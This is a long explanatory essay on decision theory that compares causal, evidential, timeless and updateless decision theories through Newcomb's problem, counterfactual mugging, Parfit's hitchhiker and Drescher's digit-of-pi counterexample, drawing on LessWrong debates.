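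Suppose a causal agent expects to play Newcomb's game tomorrow. Today it can leave its algorithm alone or add an exception that makes it take only box B in that game. If it leaves the algorithm alone, the Predictor will find a two-boxer and the agent will get $1,000. If it adds the exception, the Predictor will find a one-boxer and the agent will get $1,000,000. The rewrite affects the prediction through physical causation, so CDT favours it by $999,000. The same agent has no reason to add an exception that makes it avoid gum, because rewriting its algorithm won't change its genes.

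An agent could refuse to rewrite itself as a timeless agent because it values its way of thinking for its own sake. (Isaac Asimov once said that he would take only box A.) Yudkowsky accepts that such an agent is reflectively consistent, but only trivially, because it would keep its algorithm whatever the results.

### The Alphabetical Box

An agent can have good reason to change its decision algorithm even when nothing is wrong with it. In Yudkowsky's example, a superintelligence offers a parent box A with $1,000 or box B with $2,000, and will kill her three-year-old daughter unless she chooses by alphabetical order. It reads her thoughts, so taking box A in order to save the child doesn't count. A human probably couldn't meet this condition, but a program with access to its own code could add an exception that stopped it from calculating consequences on that one occasion. Any sensible maximiser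 of expected utility would make the change.

In a gentler version, box A is opaque and holds a million dollars if and only if a Predictor expects the player to choose alphabetically. People who choose alphabetically get rich in this game, but nobody would take that as an argument for choosing alphabetically. For reflective inconsistency to count against CDT, Yudkowsky needs a class of problems that includes Newcomb's problem and excludes this one.

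### Decision-determined problems

His class consists of decision-determined problems, in which the payoff depends on what the agent decides, not on how it decides. A problem belongs to the class if the whole mechanism that produces the payoffs can be described without mentioning anything about the agent except what it chooses in the decisions it actually faces. The mechanism may include chance.

In Newcomb's problem, the outcome depends only on the player's choice, which determines both whether box B is filled and what the player receives. The Alphabetical Box fails this test because its outcome depends on the method of choosing, and the gum problem fails because the death rate depends on a gene. Nozick's original version of Newcomb's problem also fails, because the Predictor leaves box B empty for anyone it expects to flip a coin, a rule that Yudkowsky drops.

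A record of past results can't establish that a problem belongs to the class in which only the choice matters. Suppose everyone who took vaccine A was ill for a week and everyone who took vaccine B was ill for a month. Genotype could still matter, because there may be people with a second genotype who would be ill for just a day after vaccine B, none of whom has tried it.

Yudkowsky then invents an agent called Gloria. She knows how each possible decision maps to outcomes, or to probabilities of outcomes, and makes the decision with the highest expected utility. The mapping is the same for every agent, so no agent can expect to do better than Gloria. A causal agent that expects a problem of this kind, but doesn't know which one, can resolve to do whatever Gloria would do. An evidential agent that judges algorithms only by their expected outcomes can reason the same way.

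This shows at most that other agents would imitate Gloria. To connect this to TDT, Yudkowsky says that a timeless agent with full knowledge of a decision-determined problem makes Gloria's choice. He doesn't prove this step, and could hardly have done so because he had no formal algorithm for TDT.

### "If you're so smart, why ain't you rich?"

Gibbard and Harper imagined one-boxers asking this question and answered it. If someone predicts behaviour well and pays handsomely for predicted irrationality, irrational people will be rich. On their view, a one-boxer's million is no more evidence of good judgement than the winnings of someone who chooses alphabetically.

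Yudkowsky replies by describing a Predictor that does punish people for their decision theory. It inspects the player's mind and leaves box B empty if she follows some theory Q, but fills it if she doesn't. Followers of Q then do badly whatever they choose, and everybody should take both boxes. Newcomb's Predictor, by contrast, would pay the million even to someone who took only box B because it came first in the alphabet.

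Yudkowsky and Soares add that the charge of rewarding irrationality works only against a theory already known to be bad. It can explain why alphabetical choice does well in one contrived game, because alphabetical choice does badly nearly everywhere else. When the rationality of one-boxing is itself in dispute, the charge is circular.

A causal theorist can still insist on a narrower standard of fairness that admits only what Yudkowsky calls action-determined problems, where the mechanism responds only to acts the agent has already performed. CDT does as well on these as any theory can. Yudkowsky doesn't claim to have proved that this standard is wrong, or that causal agents are irrational. He argues for the wider class because people face such problems in real life. CDT can take a good reputation into account, since reputation rests on past acts, but a blush can reveal a choice that someone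 has yet to make. The psychologist Paul Ekman spent decades learning to read such signs.

Yudkowsky correctly argues that if other people's treatment of us depends even 0.0001 on our dispositions, CDT miscalculates expected utility, but the error often won't change which act CDT recommends. In Newcomb's problem, 0.0001 is only a tenth of the dependence that would justify taking one box. When an agent has to choose an amount, such as how much money to put into each of several plans, a small error will shift the choice slightly.

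### What a causal agent would turn into

Rewriting its own algorithm helps a causal agent only if it does so before the Predictor makes its prediction. To show what can happen otherwise, Yudkowsky imagines a black hole heading for Earth. Box A contains a deflector with a 5% chance of working, and box B contains either nothing or a deflector with a 99% chance. The Predictor has already left, and a causal agent has to choose for all of humanity. The agent agrees that it would have been better to switch algorithms beforehand, but thinks that switching now is pointless. It says, "Alas for humanity that I did not consider the problem in advance!" and takes both boxes.

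The same reasoning limits what a causal agent would choose to become, even with plenty of warning. By its own calculation, one-boxing pays only against Predictors who examine it after it rewrites itself. If a Predictor examined it yesterday, one-boxing in that game would lose $1,000 and gain nothing. The agent should therefore rewrite itself to one-box when the prediction is made after the rewrite and two-box when it was made before. Yudkowsky has his causal agent, Reena, resolve to imitate Gloria on every decision-determined problem she ever encounters, but CDT doesn't give her a reason to go that far.

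In the twin dilemma, Reena's choice also depends on timing. If somebody is going to copy her after her rewrite, the copy will inherit the new algorithm, so she has a causal reason to make that algorithm cooperative. If her twin already exists, she has no such reason and will keep defecting.

An evidential agent also has trouble with timing. It can adopt a vanilla-eating algorithm before it drinks either soda, but people have the gum gene from birth, so it can't rewrite itself to chew gum before the gene is settled. If those who rewrite themselves to chew gum are also mostly carriers, rewriting is as bad a sign as chewing, so the agent won't rewrite itself.

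### A timeless agent inside the problem

In 2012 the LessWrong user drnickbone tested TDT on cases that seem to meet the paper's standard of fairness. The post, *Problematic Problems for TDT*, starts with the usual two boxes and a Predictor who always tells the truth. Box A holds $1,000. Before the player came in, the Predictor simulated this same problem as presented to an agent running TDT. It put $1,000,000 in box B if the simulated agent took only that box, and nothing if the agent took both.

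A player who runs TDT shares a logical node with the simulated agent, so she takes one box and gets $1,000,000, as in the ordinary game. A causal or evidential agent can work out that the simulated agent takes one box, conclude that box B is full, and take both boxes for $1,001,000. The Predictor could put almost a million dollars in box A without changing the timeless agent's choice, and the others would then win nearly twice as much as she does.

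The post's other problem has ten numbered boxes, one of which contains $1,000,000. The player may take exactly one. The Predictor ran repeated simulations of a TDT agent facing this problem and put the money in the box the agent was least likely to take, choosing the lowest number in case of a tie. The least likely of ten boxes can have at most a 10% chance of being taken, so a TDT agent can't win more often than that. It reaches 10% by choosing each box with equal probability, and the tie puts the money in box 1. A causal agent works this out and takes box 1. With a thousand boxes, the TDT agent's chance would drop to 0.1%, while the causal agent would still be sure to win.

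*Problematic Problems for TDT* also asks whether a TDT agent that foresaw such a game would want to turn itself into a causal agent. That would count against TDT, which is promoted on the grounds that its agents have no need to rewrite themselves. The answer seems to depend on when the simulation begins. If it begins with a TDT agent already looking at the boxes, the real agent can add an exception beforehand, take both boxes, and gain an extra $1,000, because the simulated agent lacks the exception. In the ten-box game, the exception would raise its expected winnings by $900,000. When the simulation begins this late, TDT is reflectively inconsistent in the same sense that Yudkowsky uses against CDT. If the simulation begins earlier and includes the opportunity to rewrite, the simulated agent will add the exception too, and the real one will find box B empty.

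### Are these problems fair?

drnickbone contrasts them with an openly discriminatory game in which the Predictor leaves box B empty whenever it detects a TDT agent. In the two-box game above, every player finds the same boxes with the same contents, and the payoff depends only on which ones she takes.

Commenters on *Problematic Problems for TDT* suspected that the problems still discriminated against TDT agents, only less obviously. The simulated agent uses TDT and hears the same announcement as the real one, so a TDT agent can't rule out being simulated, while any other agent can.

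One attempt to avoid this problem uses two TDT programs, Alice and Bob, that differ only in a comment giving their names. If the Predictor reveals that it simulated Alice, Bob can tell that he is the real player and take both boxes. But if a comment can make their decisions differ, it might also stop them from cooperating in a Prisoner's Dilemma. A defender of the idea replied that the dilemma is symmetrical, since each program sees a copy of itself under another name, whereas in the two-box game Bob and the simulated Alice both see Alice's code. Even if this is right, it helps TDT little, because the next Predictor can simulate Bob.

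Another commenter proposed a version that treats the two theories alike. The Predictor flips a coin to decide whether to simulate a CDT agent or a TDT agent, then fills box B if the simulated agent takes only that box. A player's average winnings depend on what her own theory recommends and on what the other one does:

| | The other theory takes one box | The other theory takes both |
|---|---|---|
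| Her theory takes one box | $1,000,000 | $500,000 |
| Her theory takes both | $501,000 | $1,000 |

TDT takes one box and CDT takes both, so the timeless agent averages $500,000 and the causal agent $501,000. Yet either agent would average $499,000 more by taking one box than by taking both, whatever the other does. As another commenter pointed out, the causal agent has made a mistake that costs it less than it costs the timeless agent. This defence of TDT's choice seems right to me. It also means that earning more than a rival is poor evidence of having chosen well, and one-boxers have relied heavily on such comparisons.

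The ten-box game works against any theory that always gives an answer, since the Predictor can simulate a follower of that theory instead. *Desiderata for decision theory*, a list of research goals, includes optimal action in every fair problem, where a problem is fair if an agent's success depends only on its action. The ten-box game is fair by that definition, so no theory can meet this goal.

It also causes trouble for Gloria. Suppose the Predictor simulates her and puts the money in the box she is least likely to take. By definition she knows which box that is and takes it, but then it isn't the box she is least likely to take. An agent like Gloria therefore can't exist for every decision-determined problem, so that class of problems is too wide for the paper's argument.

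Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge a similar case, a game that punishes anyone who acts like a copy of Fiona, their functional agent. They call it intuitively unfair to her and suggest comparing her score with a causal agent's score in a matching game built around a copy of him. They don't know how to construct such matching games in general. They say only that they haven't been able to construct an intuitively fair problem in which their theory loses to a rival, so they rely on intuition to judge fairness, which Yudkowsky's definition was meant to settle.

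The argument supports a narrower claim than the one in Yudkowsky's abstract, namely that a causal agent with enough warning would become a one-boxer for future Predictors and would have its own reason to do so. Whether a designer should prefer TDT to unmodified CDT depends partly on which games the agent will play, a question that *Problematic Problems for TDT* leaves open. With $1,000 in box A, TDT earns $999,000 more than CDT in Newcomb's problem and $1,000 less in drnickbone's two-box version, so the second game would have to be more than 999 times as common for CDT to earn more overall. However, a single ten-box game would cancel most of TDT's gain from one Newcomb's problem.

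## Updating on what the agent has seen

A TDT agent would also wish it had a different algorithm in a game that LessWrong contributor Vladimir Nesov described in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009).

The Predictor, which never lies, tells you that it has just tossed a fair coin. The coin landed tails, so the Predictor is asking you for $100. It would have given you $10,000 if the coin had landed heads, but only if it predicted that you would pay after tails.

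| | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| You would pay after tails | +$10,000 | −$100 |
| You would refuse after tails | $0 | $0 |

Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. Paying is still better with an imperfect Predictor, as long as its forecast has a more than 50.5% chance of being right whichever way you would decide.

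Nesov's setup rules out some easy reasons for paying. You first hear of the game after the toss, so you couldn't have committed to paying by contract. The coin is deterministic and lands the same way in nearly all the branches of many-worlds quantum mechanics, so you can't count on another version of you collecting the $10,000. You will also never meet the Predictor again.

### Why TDT keeps the $100

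Let D be the output of the computation that you run when the Predictor asks for the money. The timeless decision diagram has these arrows:

- from D to your response and to the Predictor's forecast
- from the coin to whether the Predictor asks you for money
- from the coin, the forecast and your response to your winnings

The coin is a gating variable, like the gum gene, so it has no arrow to D. D has no arrow to the coin either.

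A TDT agent starts from what it knows, including that the coin landed tails. To evaluate paying, it sets D to "pay". The forecast changes to match, but after tails the forecast doesn't affect the payoff, so the agent expects to lose $100. It expects to lose nothing if it sets D to "refuse", so it refuses. An agent that expected to face many such coin tosses would rewrite itself to pay.

Yudkowsky conceded this in July 2009, using a version with stakes of $1,000 and $1,000,000. He thought paying was obviously the only reflectively consistent answer, but wrote, "I don't have a general theory which replies 'Yes'." He wanted to decide as if he didn't know how the coin had landed, and then act on that decision even though he did know. He could describe this informally but had no algorithm for it.

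The question came up again in the forum thread *Does TDT pay in Counterfactual Mugging?* (2010), where one answer was that TDT is too underspecified to say. According to that answer, Nesov thought one could set the theory up by hand to make it pay, though others were sceptical. According to a comment under *Counterfactual mugging: alien abduction edition*, a TDT agent can be made to reach any decision an updateless agent would reach if its graph explicitly includes the heads world as something the agent still cares about. But the commenter added that TDT doesn't reach these decisions naturally, because someone has to know the desired answer first and draw the graph to fit it.

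### Full boxes and a ride to town

TDT doesn't hold every observation fixed. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the player can see that box B holds $1,000,000. The Predictor put the money there because it expected her to take only box B after seeing the money. If she treats the contents as settled, taking both boxes pays $1,001,000 and taking only box B pays $1,000,000.

A TDT agent instead lets D stand for its output on seeing a full box and recomputes whatever depends on D, including the contents of the box. If D is "both boxes", the Predictor foresees this and leaves box B empty, so the agent sees an empty box and gets at most $1,000. If D is "one box", the agent gets the million. It therefore takes only box B, even though it can see the other $1,000. Schwarz uses this case as one of his objections to TDT's successor, which also recommends one-boxing here.

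A puzzle named after the philosopher Derek Parfit has the same structure. You are dying of thirst in a desert when a driver stops and offers to take you to town if you will give him $100 from a cash machine there. You are both perfectly selfish, and nobody can enforce the deal. In Yudkowsky's version, the driver is Paul Ekman, the expert on facial expressions, so lying won't work. If you are a causal agent, you will have no reason to pay once you reach town. You know this in the desert, and the driver reads it in your face, so he leaves you there.

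*Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* says that a TDT agent pays, even without a promise or earlier commitment. In town, the agent reasons that if its computation had output "refuse", the driver would have left it in the desert. It knows that it has been rescued, but the rescue depends on D, so it recomputes the rescue along with everything else downstream of D. According to the post, the agent would pay even if the driver had judged it without its knowledge, as long as it had good evidence that the driver's judgement was accurate. An EDT agent refuses, because it is already in town and would learn nothing about its rescue from refusing.

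### Two orders of conditioning and intervening

Some forum readers doubted that a TDT agent pays the driver. They argued that an agent that updates on being in town should conclude that paying only loses money, and that any theory on which the agent pays the driver must also have it pay the Predictor after tails. Yudkowsky's formula in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* allows this doubt because it evaluates each output given the "rest of universe", which could be taken to include the town. His post the next day ruled out that reading by saying that the agent recomputes known descendants of its output.

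The disagreement is about whether to set the decision or condition on the observation first. In Pearl's notation, p(x | do(D = d), o) is the probability of x among worlds where somebody first sets D to d and the agent then observes o. Suppose the driver misreads one passenger in a million. Among the worlds where D is "refuse" and you still reach town, you always keep your $100, so refusing looks better. With a perfect driver there are no such worlds, so the formula is undefined.

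Pearl uses the other order for questions about what would have happened. The agent first uses its observation to update its beliefs about the background terms and everything else not downstream of D. It then sets D and recomputes the rest. The agent learns little from being in town about how often drivers misread people, so when it sets D to "refuse", it calculates that the driver almost certainly leaves it behind.

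This second order treats the coin and the town differently. The coin is not downstream of D, so it stays at tails, while the rescue is downstream and can change. A theory can therefore pay the driver and still refuse the Predictor:

| What the agent has seen | Observation held fixed | Observation recomputed if downstream (TDT) | No updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box B is full | Takes both boxes | Takes one box | Takes one box |
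| It has reached town | Refuses to pay | Pays | Pays |
| The coin landed tails | Refuses to pay | Refuses to pay | Pays |

A small chance that the Predictor errs can turn one kind of case into the other. In a related problem from Drescher's *Good and Real*, the Predictor fills a transparent box B only if it expects the player to take just that box whether she sees it full or empty, and it is wrong 1% of the time. If a player who is nearly sure that she would take one box either way finds box B empty, she should conclude that the Predictor has made a mistake. The mistake is not downstream of her decision, so a TDT agent holds it fixed, just as it holds the coin at tails, and gains nothing by leaving the $1,000.

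Drescher argues that the player should leave the $1,000 even when she sees that box B is empty. The expected payoffs before the game favour this policy. If errors can go either way, a player who would take only box B in both situations expects 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. A player who would take both boxes on seeing box B empty, but only box B on seeing it full, expects 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990.

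### A theory without updating

Nesov had been arguing for months that an agent should judge its whole strategy by its original probabilities. In August 2009, Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* turned this idea into a decision algorithm, the first version of updateless decision theory (UDT).

Dai represents the agent as a program S. Its input X is a string containing all its memories and sensory data, and it returns an output Y. S has a list of programs that the universe might be, with a weight for each, and a utility function over how those programs run. For each possible Y, it works out how the programs would run if S returned Y on input X, then adds up the utilities using the original weights. It returns the output with the highest total. The agent uses X to identify which of its outputs it is choosing, but never to change the weights.

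Dai writes the coin toss as a short program in which the agent, S, starts with $100. (He swaps heads and tails, which makes no difference.) If S pays when asked, it ends with $0 if it loses the toss and $10,100 if it wins, an average of $5,050. If it refuses, it ends with $100 either way. Paying therefore averages $4,950 more, as before, and S still counts the winning outcome after learning that it lost.

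Dai's second example shows that an agent can learn without ever changing its weights. An urn contains five red balls and five white ones. The agent sees them drawn one at a time, and before each draw it states a probability p that the next ball is red. It scores log₂ p if the ball is red and log₂(1 − p) if it is white. Suppose the first ball is red. The agent receives the input "one red ball so far" only in orderings that start with red. Its answer to this input doesn't affect its score in the other orderings, so it can ignore them when choosing that answer. The second ball is also red in 4/9 of the orderings that start with red, so answering 4/9 maximises the average score.

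An agent that updated on the first ball would also say 4/9. UDT differs from ordinary updating only when the agent's output on one input affects what happens in worlds where it never receives that input. If the coin lands heads, nobody asks you for $100, but the Predictor's forecast of how you would have answered still determines whether you get $10,000.

### From single outputs to policies

Dai's first version, now called UDT 1.0, chooses an output only for the input the agent has received. According to LessWrong's wiki entry on updateless decision theory, he noticed that this sometimes stops agents from coordinating. In February 2010 he proposed a revision, UDT 1.1.

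Suppose somebody copies an agent and labels the copies 1 and 2. Each copy must choose A or B without communicating, and both win $10 if their choices differ. Copy 1 should choose A if copy 2 will choose B, but it has no reason to expect copy 2 to choose B rather than A. Copy 2 is in the same position. The copies run the same program on different inputs, but neither can work out which choice goes with which label by reasoning about one output at a time.

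UDT 1.1 first chooses a policy, which maps every input to an output, and then looks up the output for the input it received. Of the four policies in this game, the two that give both labels the same choice win nothing, and the other two win $10 for each copy. Any fixed tie-breaking rule, such as taking the first winning policy in alphabetical order, leads both copies to the same policy, and each then makes the choice that policy assigns to its label.

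Choosing a whole policy is a harder computational problem than choosing a single output. An agent that has made ten yes-or-no observations could have received any of 1,024 inputs. If it has two possible outputs for each, it has 2¹⁰²⁴ policies to compare, a number with 309 digits. Dai presented his original algorithm as a brute-force search only for simplicity and expected a real agent to need a cleverer method.

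UDT also gives probability a smaller role than most people do, because some questions that seem to be about what to believe become questions about whom the agent cares about. Suppose a fair coin is tossed. If it lands tails, you wake up alone in a red room. If it lands heads, one copy of you wakes up in a red room and a million copies wake up in green ones. If you wake up in a red room and reason as though you were equally likely to be any of the copies, the color is overwhelming evidence of tails. An updateless agent notes that each world contains exactly one copy that sees red, and if it values that copy's winnings equally in both worlds, it bets as though heads and tails were still equally likely. It would bet differently if it cared about the average winnings of all the copies in each world.

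### Should anyone pay?

Nearly everybody agrees that if you can commit in advance to paying, you should. LessWrong's wiki entry on counterfactual mugging says the dispute is about what to do if you didn't commit. It also says Yudkowsky thinks most people say yes to paying if the Predictor is a familiar part of the environment that regularly makes such offers.

One reader of *Counterfactual Mugging* imagined the coin landing heads and the Predictor explaining that it would have given you $10,000 but had foreseen your refusal. You would then wish you were the sort of person who pays, the reader argued, and to be the sort of person who does something in a given situation, you have to do it when the situation arises. Another reader replied that the two scenarios are no longer equally likely once the coin has landed, that the game won't be repeated, and that paying now doesn't raise the chance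 of getting $10,000.

This reply has some force. The driver takes only agents disposed to pay out of the desert, so an agent disposed to refuse never reaches town. In the coin game, however, an agent disposed to refuse does sometimes face the request, and it then keeps its $100. An agent that pays has to give weight to a world it knows isn't the actual one.

Forum participants devised a symmetrical game to make refusal look worse. Whichever way the coin lands, the Predictor asks for $100 and then hands over $10,000 if you would have paid had it landed the other way. Someone who pays on both sides always ends up $9,900 richer, and someone who refuses on both always gets nothing. A person who would give the same answer on both sides has a reason to pay in this game, because her actual answer matches the one that determines whether she really receives $10,000. She can still refuse in Nesov's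 original game, so the symmetrical game doesn't settle that case.

Other readers objected to the payer's calculation by imagining a being called No-mega, which gives you $10,000 if you would have refused to pay the original Predictor. If you will meet one of the two, with probability p that it is No-mega, then being a payer is worth (1 − p) × $4,950 and being a refuser is worth p × $10,000. Paying is the better policy only if p is below about 33%. An updateless agent can't dismiss No-mega on the grounds that it is facing the Predictor, because it may not update on that observation and has to use the probabilities it assigned before meeting either being.

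UDT's starting point seems a more serious problem for it than the loss of $100. The calculation that gives $4,950 starts just before the toss, when the agent already knows that the Predictor exists, is honest and follows these rules. UDT starts before any observation, when the agent has no evidence for any of this. It therefore recommends paying, as Nesov does, only if beings that reward payers are sufficiently more probable at that point than beings that reward refusers.

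### Dai's doubts and more recent work

In a 2023 post, *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai wrote that he was no longer sure UDT was "even on the right track". He thought it had revealed many new problems, and that academic philosophers might have taken more interest if its supporters had presented it that way.

One of these problems concerns values that refer to the agent itself, which Dai calls indexical. UDT's utility function ranges over the histories of whole worlds, so it can't express a preference like "I, this copy, should be comfortable". Humans seem to have such preferences, but they don't survive reflection unchanged, because two copies who each favour themselves will disagree about what to do. Indexical values can also explain why a selfish person refuses in the coin game. On this view, she cares about both of her possible futures before the toss, but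 afterwards only about the one she is in. UDT avoids the problem by assuming an agent whose concerns never narrow in this way.

Another problem arises if the Predictor uses a distant digit of π instead of a coin. To treat the digit like the coin, the agent has to decide using the beliefs it had before calculating the digit. *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* had already pointed out that UDT counts copies of the agent in worlds known to be inconsistent, such as one where the third decimal digit of π is 3. But an agent that ignored everything it had learned about arithmetic could hardly calculate anything, and Dai says it isn't clear how to make the most obvious version of the idea work. He also worries that agents will race to commit first. In a game of chicken, a driver who throws away her steering wheel first forces the other to swerve. Agents that can commit by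 reasoning alone therefore have an incentive to do so before thinking about each other, and may both commit and crash.

Dai's list includes a case he first raised in 2009, in the discussion under *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*. Three programs, two running TDT and one running CDT, are paired at random for a single Prisoner's Dilemma, and nobody knows which is which. Mutual cooperation gives each program 5, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 6 while its partner gets 0. For a TDT program, cooperating has an expected value of 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 0 = 2.5, since its partner may be the other TDT program, and defecting has a value of 1. It therefore cooperates, and the CDT program defects and gets 6, where it would have got 5 if it had run TDT too. A causal agent in this population has no reason to become timeless or updateless, which weakens the argument that other agents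 would choose to convert.

A commenter on Dai's 2023 post replied that it is always an advantage to have others think your choices are linked to theirs when you know they aren't, so we learn nothing special about these theories from the case. Another commenter, who was developing a mathematical theory of learning agents, disputed that the problems were wide open and thought that recent results supported the intuition behind UDT, if not its old formal versions. Dai still considered most of the problems wide open.

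The post *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* proposes keeping UDT's recommendations but taking them out of decision theory. It describes the reason for paying as something like cooperation with your past self. This makes paying the driver look like keeping a promise. This explanation fits the coin game less well, because your past self had never heard of the game and asked nothing of you.

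*On The Independence Axiom* (2026) connects UDT to the independence axiom, a basic assumption of expected utility theory. Under this axiom, if you prefer one prospect to another, you should still prefer it after mixing each with the same third prospect in the same proportion. People with the Allais preferences violate it. The post argues that an agent can drop the axiom without becoming irrational or exploitable, and that research on updateless agents has been converging on the same conclusion. Counterfactual mugging alone doesn't show this. An updateless agent prefers keeping $100 to losing it, yet prefers to pay when the heads branch is included. The axiom doesn't apply here because the heads branch gives $10,000 to payers and nothing to refusers, so the two options aren't mixed with the same third prospect. Dai's 2009 algorithm still maximises an expected utility with fixed weights.

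## Why the graph could not be drawn by rule, and the move to functional decision theory

An updateless agent pays after the coin toss and a TDT agent doesn't, but giving up updating doesn't provide a way to draw the graph. Two calculators working on the same sum can clearly share one logical node, as can Andy and an exact simulation of him. But most predictors, opponents and neighbours run computations that differ from the agent's own, and TDT has no rule for deciding which of those computations depend on the agent's output.

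Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, a draft from a website of explanations that Yudkowsky helped to start, describes an election with 50,220 votes for Kang and 50,833 for Kodos. One more vote for Kang would not change the result, so a causal agent may as well stay at home. A timeless agent who prefers Kang has to consider how many of his other supporters are staying at home because of the same reasoning. If there are 614 of them, counting herself, then setting the output of that reasoning to "vote" elects Kang, but if there are 600, he still loses. That number depends on how similar two people's reasoning has to be before they share a node, which TDT doesn't specify.

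### Implication has no direction

Yudkowsky saw the difficulty in 2010, when he called Bayesian networks, which are graphs with a probability table at each node, "poorly suited for representing uncertainty about mathematical proofs". In his example of a chain of proofs, someone who knows that A is true, that A implies B and that B implies C has nothing left to learn about C.

A graph can imitate this if each arrow carries a probability of 1. The harder question is which way the arrows should point. Suppose a reasoner knows that A implies B and gives A a probability of 50%. If A is false, she thinks B is equally likely to be true or false, so B has a probability of 75% overall. She can draw an arrow from A to B, with B certain given A and 50% likely otherwise. Or she can draw it from B to A, with A two-thirds likely given B and impossible otherwise. Both graphs give exactly the same joint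 probabilities, but they disagree about interventions:

| | Arrow from A to B | Arrow from B to A |
|---|---|---|
| Set A to true | B becomes certain | B stays at 75% |
| Set B to false | A stays at 50% | A becomes impossible |

Each graph has one intervention after which A may be true and B false, although the reasoner knows that this can't happen. Such a mismatch is harmless in the case of rain and a wet sidewalk, because a bucket of water can override the usual causes and wet the sidewalk without rain, but nothing can override an implication.

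TDT mostly avoids the choice by pointing every arrow away from the agent's decision. If two computations provably always give the same answer, they share a node. If the Predictor is only approximately right, the prediction gets its own node and an arrow from the decision, a step Yudkowsky called ad hoc.

One of his reasons for the arrow is that the Predictor's error is a discoverable fact about the world, since it depends on which approximation the Predictor happened to run. He also points out that mathematicians already use probabilistic predictions of a computation's answer. For example, the Rabin–Miller test checks whether a number is prime by testing it against randomly chosen bases. A composite number passes for at most a quarter of the bases, so its chance of passing five independent tests is at most 1 in 1,024.

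That comparison makes the arrow look better justified than it is. The one-quarter figure is proved for every composite number. Andy has no proof of how often the Predictor's shortcut would match each of his possible outputs, only a record of how it handled outputs that players actually gave. He also needs to know what else would be different if his output were different. The primality test is used only to judge how likely a number is to be prime, not to work out what else would change if a prime number were composite. Yudkowsky left a decision theory without causal graphs as "a project beyond the ambition of this present essay".

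### Drescher's digit of π

Drescher had asked Yudkowsky what it means for one computation to depend on another. Yudkowsky answered that a computation depends on the agent's if, given what we currently know, supposing different outputs for the agent's computation lets us infer something new about the other computation's output. In the nicest case, each possible output of one settles the exact output of the other. On 4 February 2010, Drescher posted a counterexample in *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)*.

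This problem is a version of the transparent Newcomb's problem. The Predictor has an infallible simulator, which predicts whether the player will take just the large box if she sees $1,000,000 in it. The Predictor also picks a very large number i at random and computes whether the ith digit of π is zero. The player learns i but can't calculate the digit, so she assigns a 10% probability to its being zero. The Predictor fills the large box if either the simulator predicts one-boxing or the digit is zero, but not both.

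| Player's response to a full box | Digit is zero (10%) | Digit is not zero (90%) |
|---|---|---|
| Takes one box | Large box is empty | Large box is full |
| Takes both boxes | Large box is full | Large box is empty |

Suppose the player sees the million. If her computation outputs "one box", she can infer that the digit isn't zero, and if it outputs "both boxes", she can infer that it is. By Yudkowsky's definition, the digit therefore depends on her decision. If she has bet a billion dollars on the digit being zero, then under TDT she should take both boxes to make it zero, even though her decision can't change the digits of π.

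Some readers couldn't see the mistake. After all, everyone who sees a full box and takes both does turn out to have a zero digit. Drescher suggested imagining many trials, each with its own player and its own i. The digit is zero in about 10% of them whatever the players are disposed to do. But the box is full for 90% of the players who would take one box and only 10% of those who would take both. If players who find the large box empty take the $1,000 from the small one, the averages are:

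Take one box when it is full: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $1,000 = $900,100

Take both boxes when it is full: 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

The billion-dollar bet adds the same $100 million to each line, so it gives no reason to take both boxes.

Arbital has a case with the same logic but no mathematics. You own an apartment building and receive a letter from someone who is always truthful and very good at predicting people. The writer asks for $1,000 and says that either your building has termites, which would cost $1,000,000 to fix, or the writer predicted that you would pay, but not both. An evidential agent pays, because paying would be a sign that there are no termites. A timeless agent refuses, because nobody would draw an arrow from a decision about a letter to an infestation. If t is the probability of termites and the writer sends the letter whenever its claim is true,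 being someone who pays costs an extra (1 − t) × $1,000 on average and prevents no damage.

An ordinary causal graph protects the agent from the letter but not from the digit, because she is supposed to place the logical arrows using the definition of dependence between computations, and that definition has just produced a wrong arrow.

### Two proposed repairs

Yudkowsky replied that Drescher had found an unfinished part of the theory. He saw two ways forward and discussed them with Drescher and others under *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)*.

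One proposal was to build a complete graph of mathematical facts, showing which facts make which others true. An agent could then work out what would follow if any of them were different. Drescher asked what the arrows would represent and what would prevent loops, since facts often imply each other. He wasn't sure that mathematical counterfactuals were coherent. Another reader expected such a graph to be full of loops, and infinite for most interesting theories, and saw no satisfactory way to define an intervention on it.

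Drescher also thought that a general method for answering questions about mathematical counterfactuals would make the rest of TDT unnecessary. An agent with such a method could describe the whole problem as mathematics and ask directly whether one-boxing leads to a million dollars. Dai later raised the same possibility.

In an exchange with Dai about Drescher's earlier A6 example, Yudkowsky had given a partial answer. A program can't fully simulate a universe that contains it, because the states of its own circuits affect their surroundings, if only through gravity, and it would need those states before it had computed them. It therefore has to approximate the world with a causal graph. Pearl gave rules for using such a graph once it exists, but Yudkowsky admitted that it was "still magic" how a program would come up with one.

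He preferred his other suggestion, which was to treat mathematical knowledge differently when it comes from looking at the world. The player learns that exactly one of the two statements is true by seeing a full box, not by proving it. The box is a physical object with arrows from her decision and the digit, so setting her decision changes what the box contains but not the digit.

Drescher doubted that anyone could separate knowledge gained by mathematics from knowledge gained by observation. When you read on an automatic theorem prover's screen that a conjecture is true, you could be said to have learned it either way. If it counts as observation, TDT has to ignore proofs that it needs. If it counts as mathematics, the Predictor can bring the problem back by simulating the universe from its initial conditions and telling the player, as a mathematical fact about that simulation, that the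 large box contains a million dollars. She can then make the same bad inference about π with her eyes shut.

Yudkowsky next tried a rule about time. Whenever the decision computation has already finished somewhere in the agent's physical model of the world, the agent should treat the result as a physical event and let everything else follow from it by causal arrows. Otherwise, he wrote, the decision would be correlated with the price of fish and the weather "via the magic of xor". (Xor means "exactly one of these is true".) He thought the rule looked a bit ad hoc but noticed that it also solved another problem.

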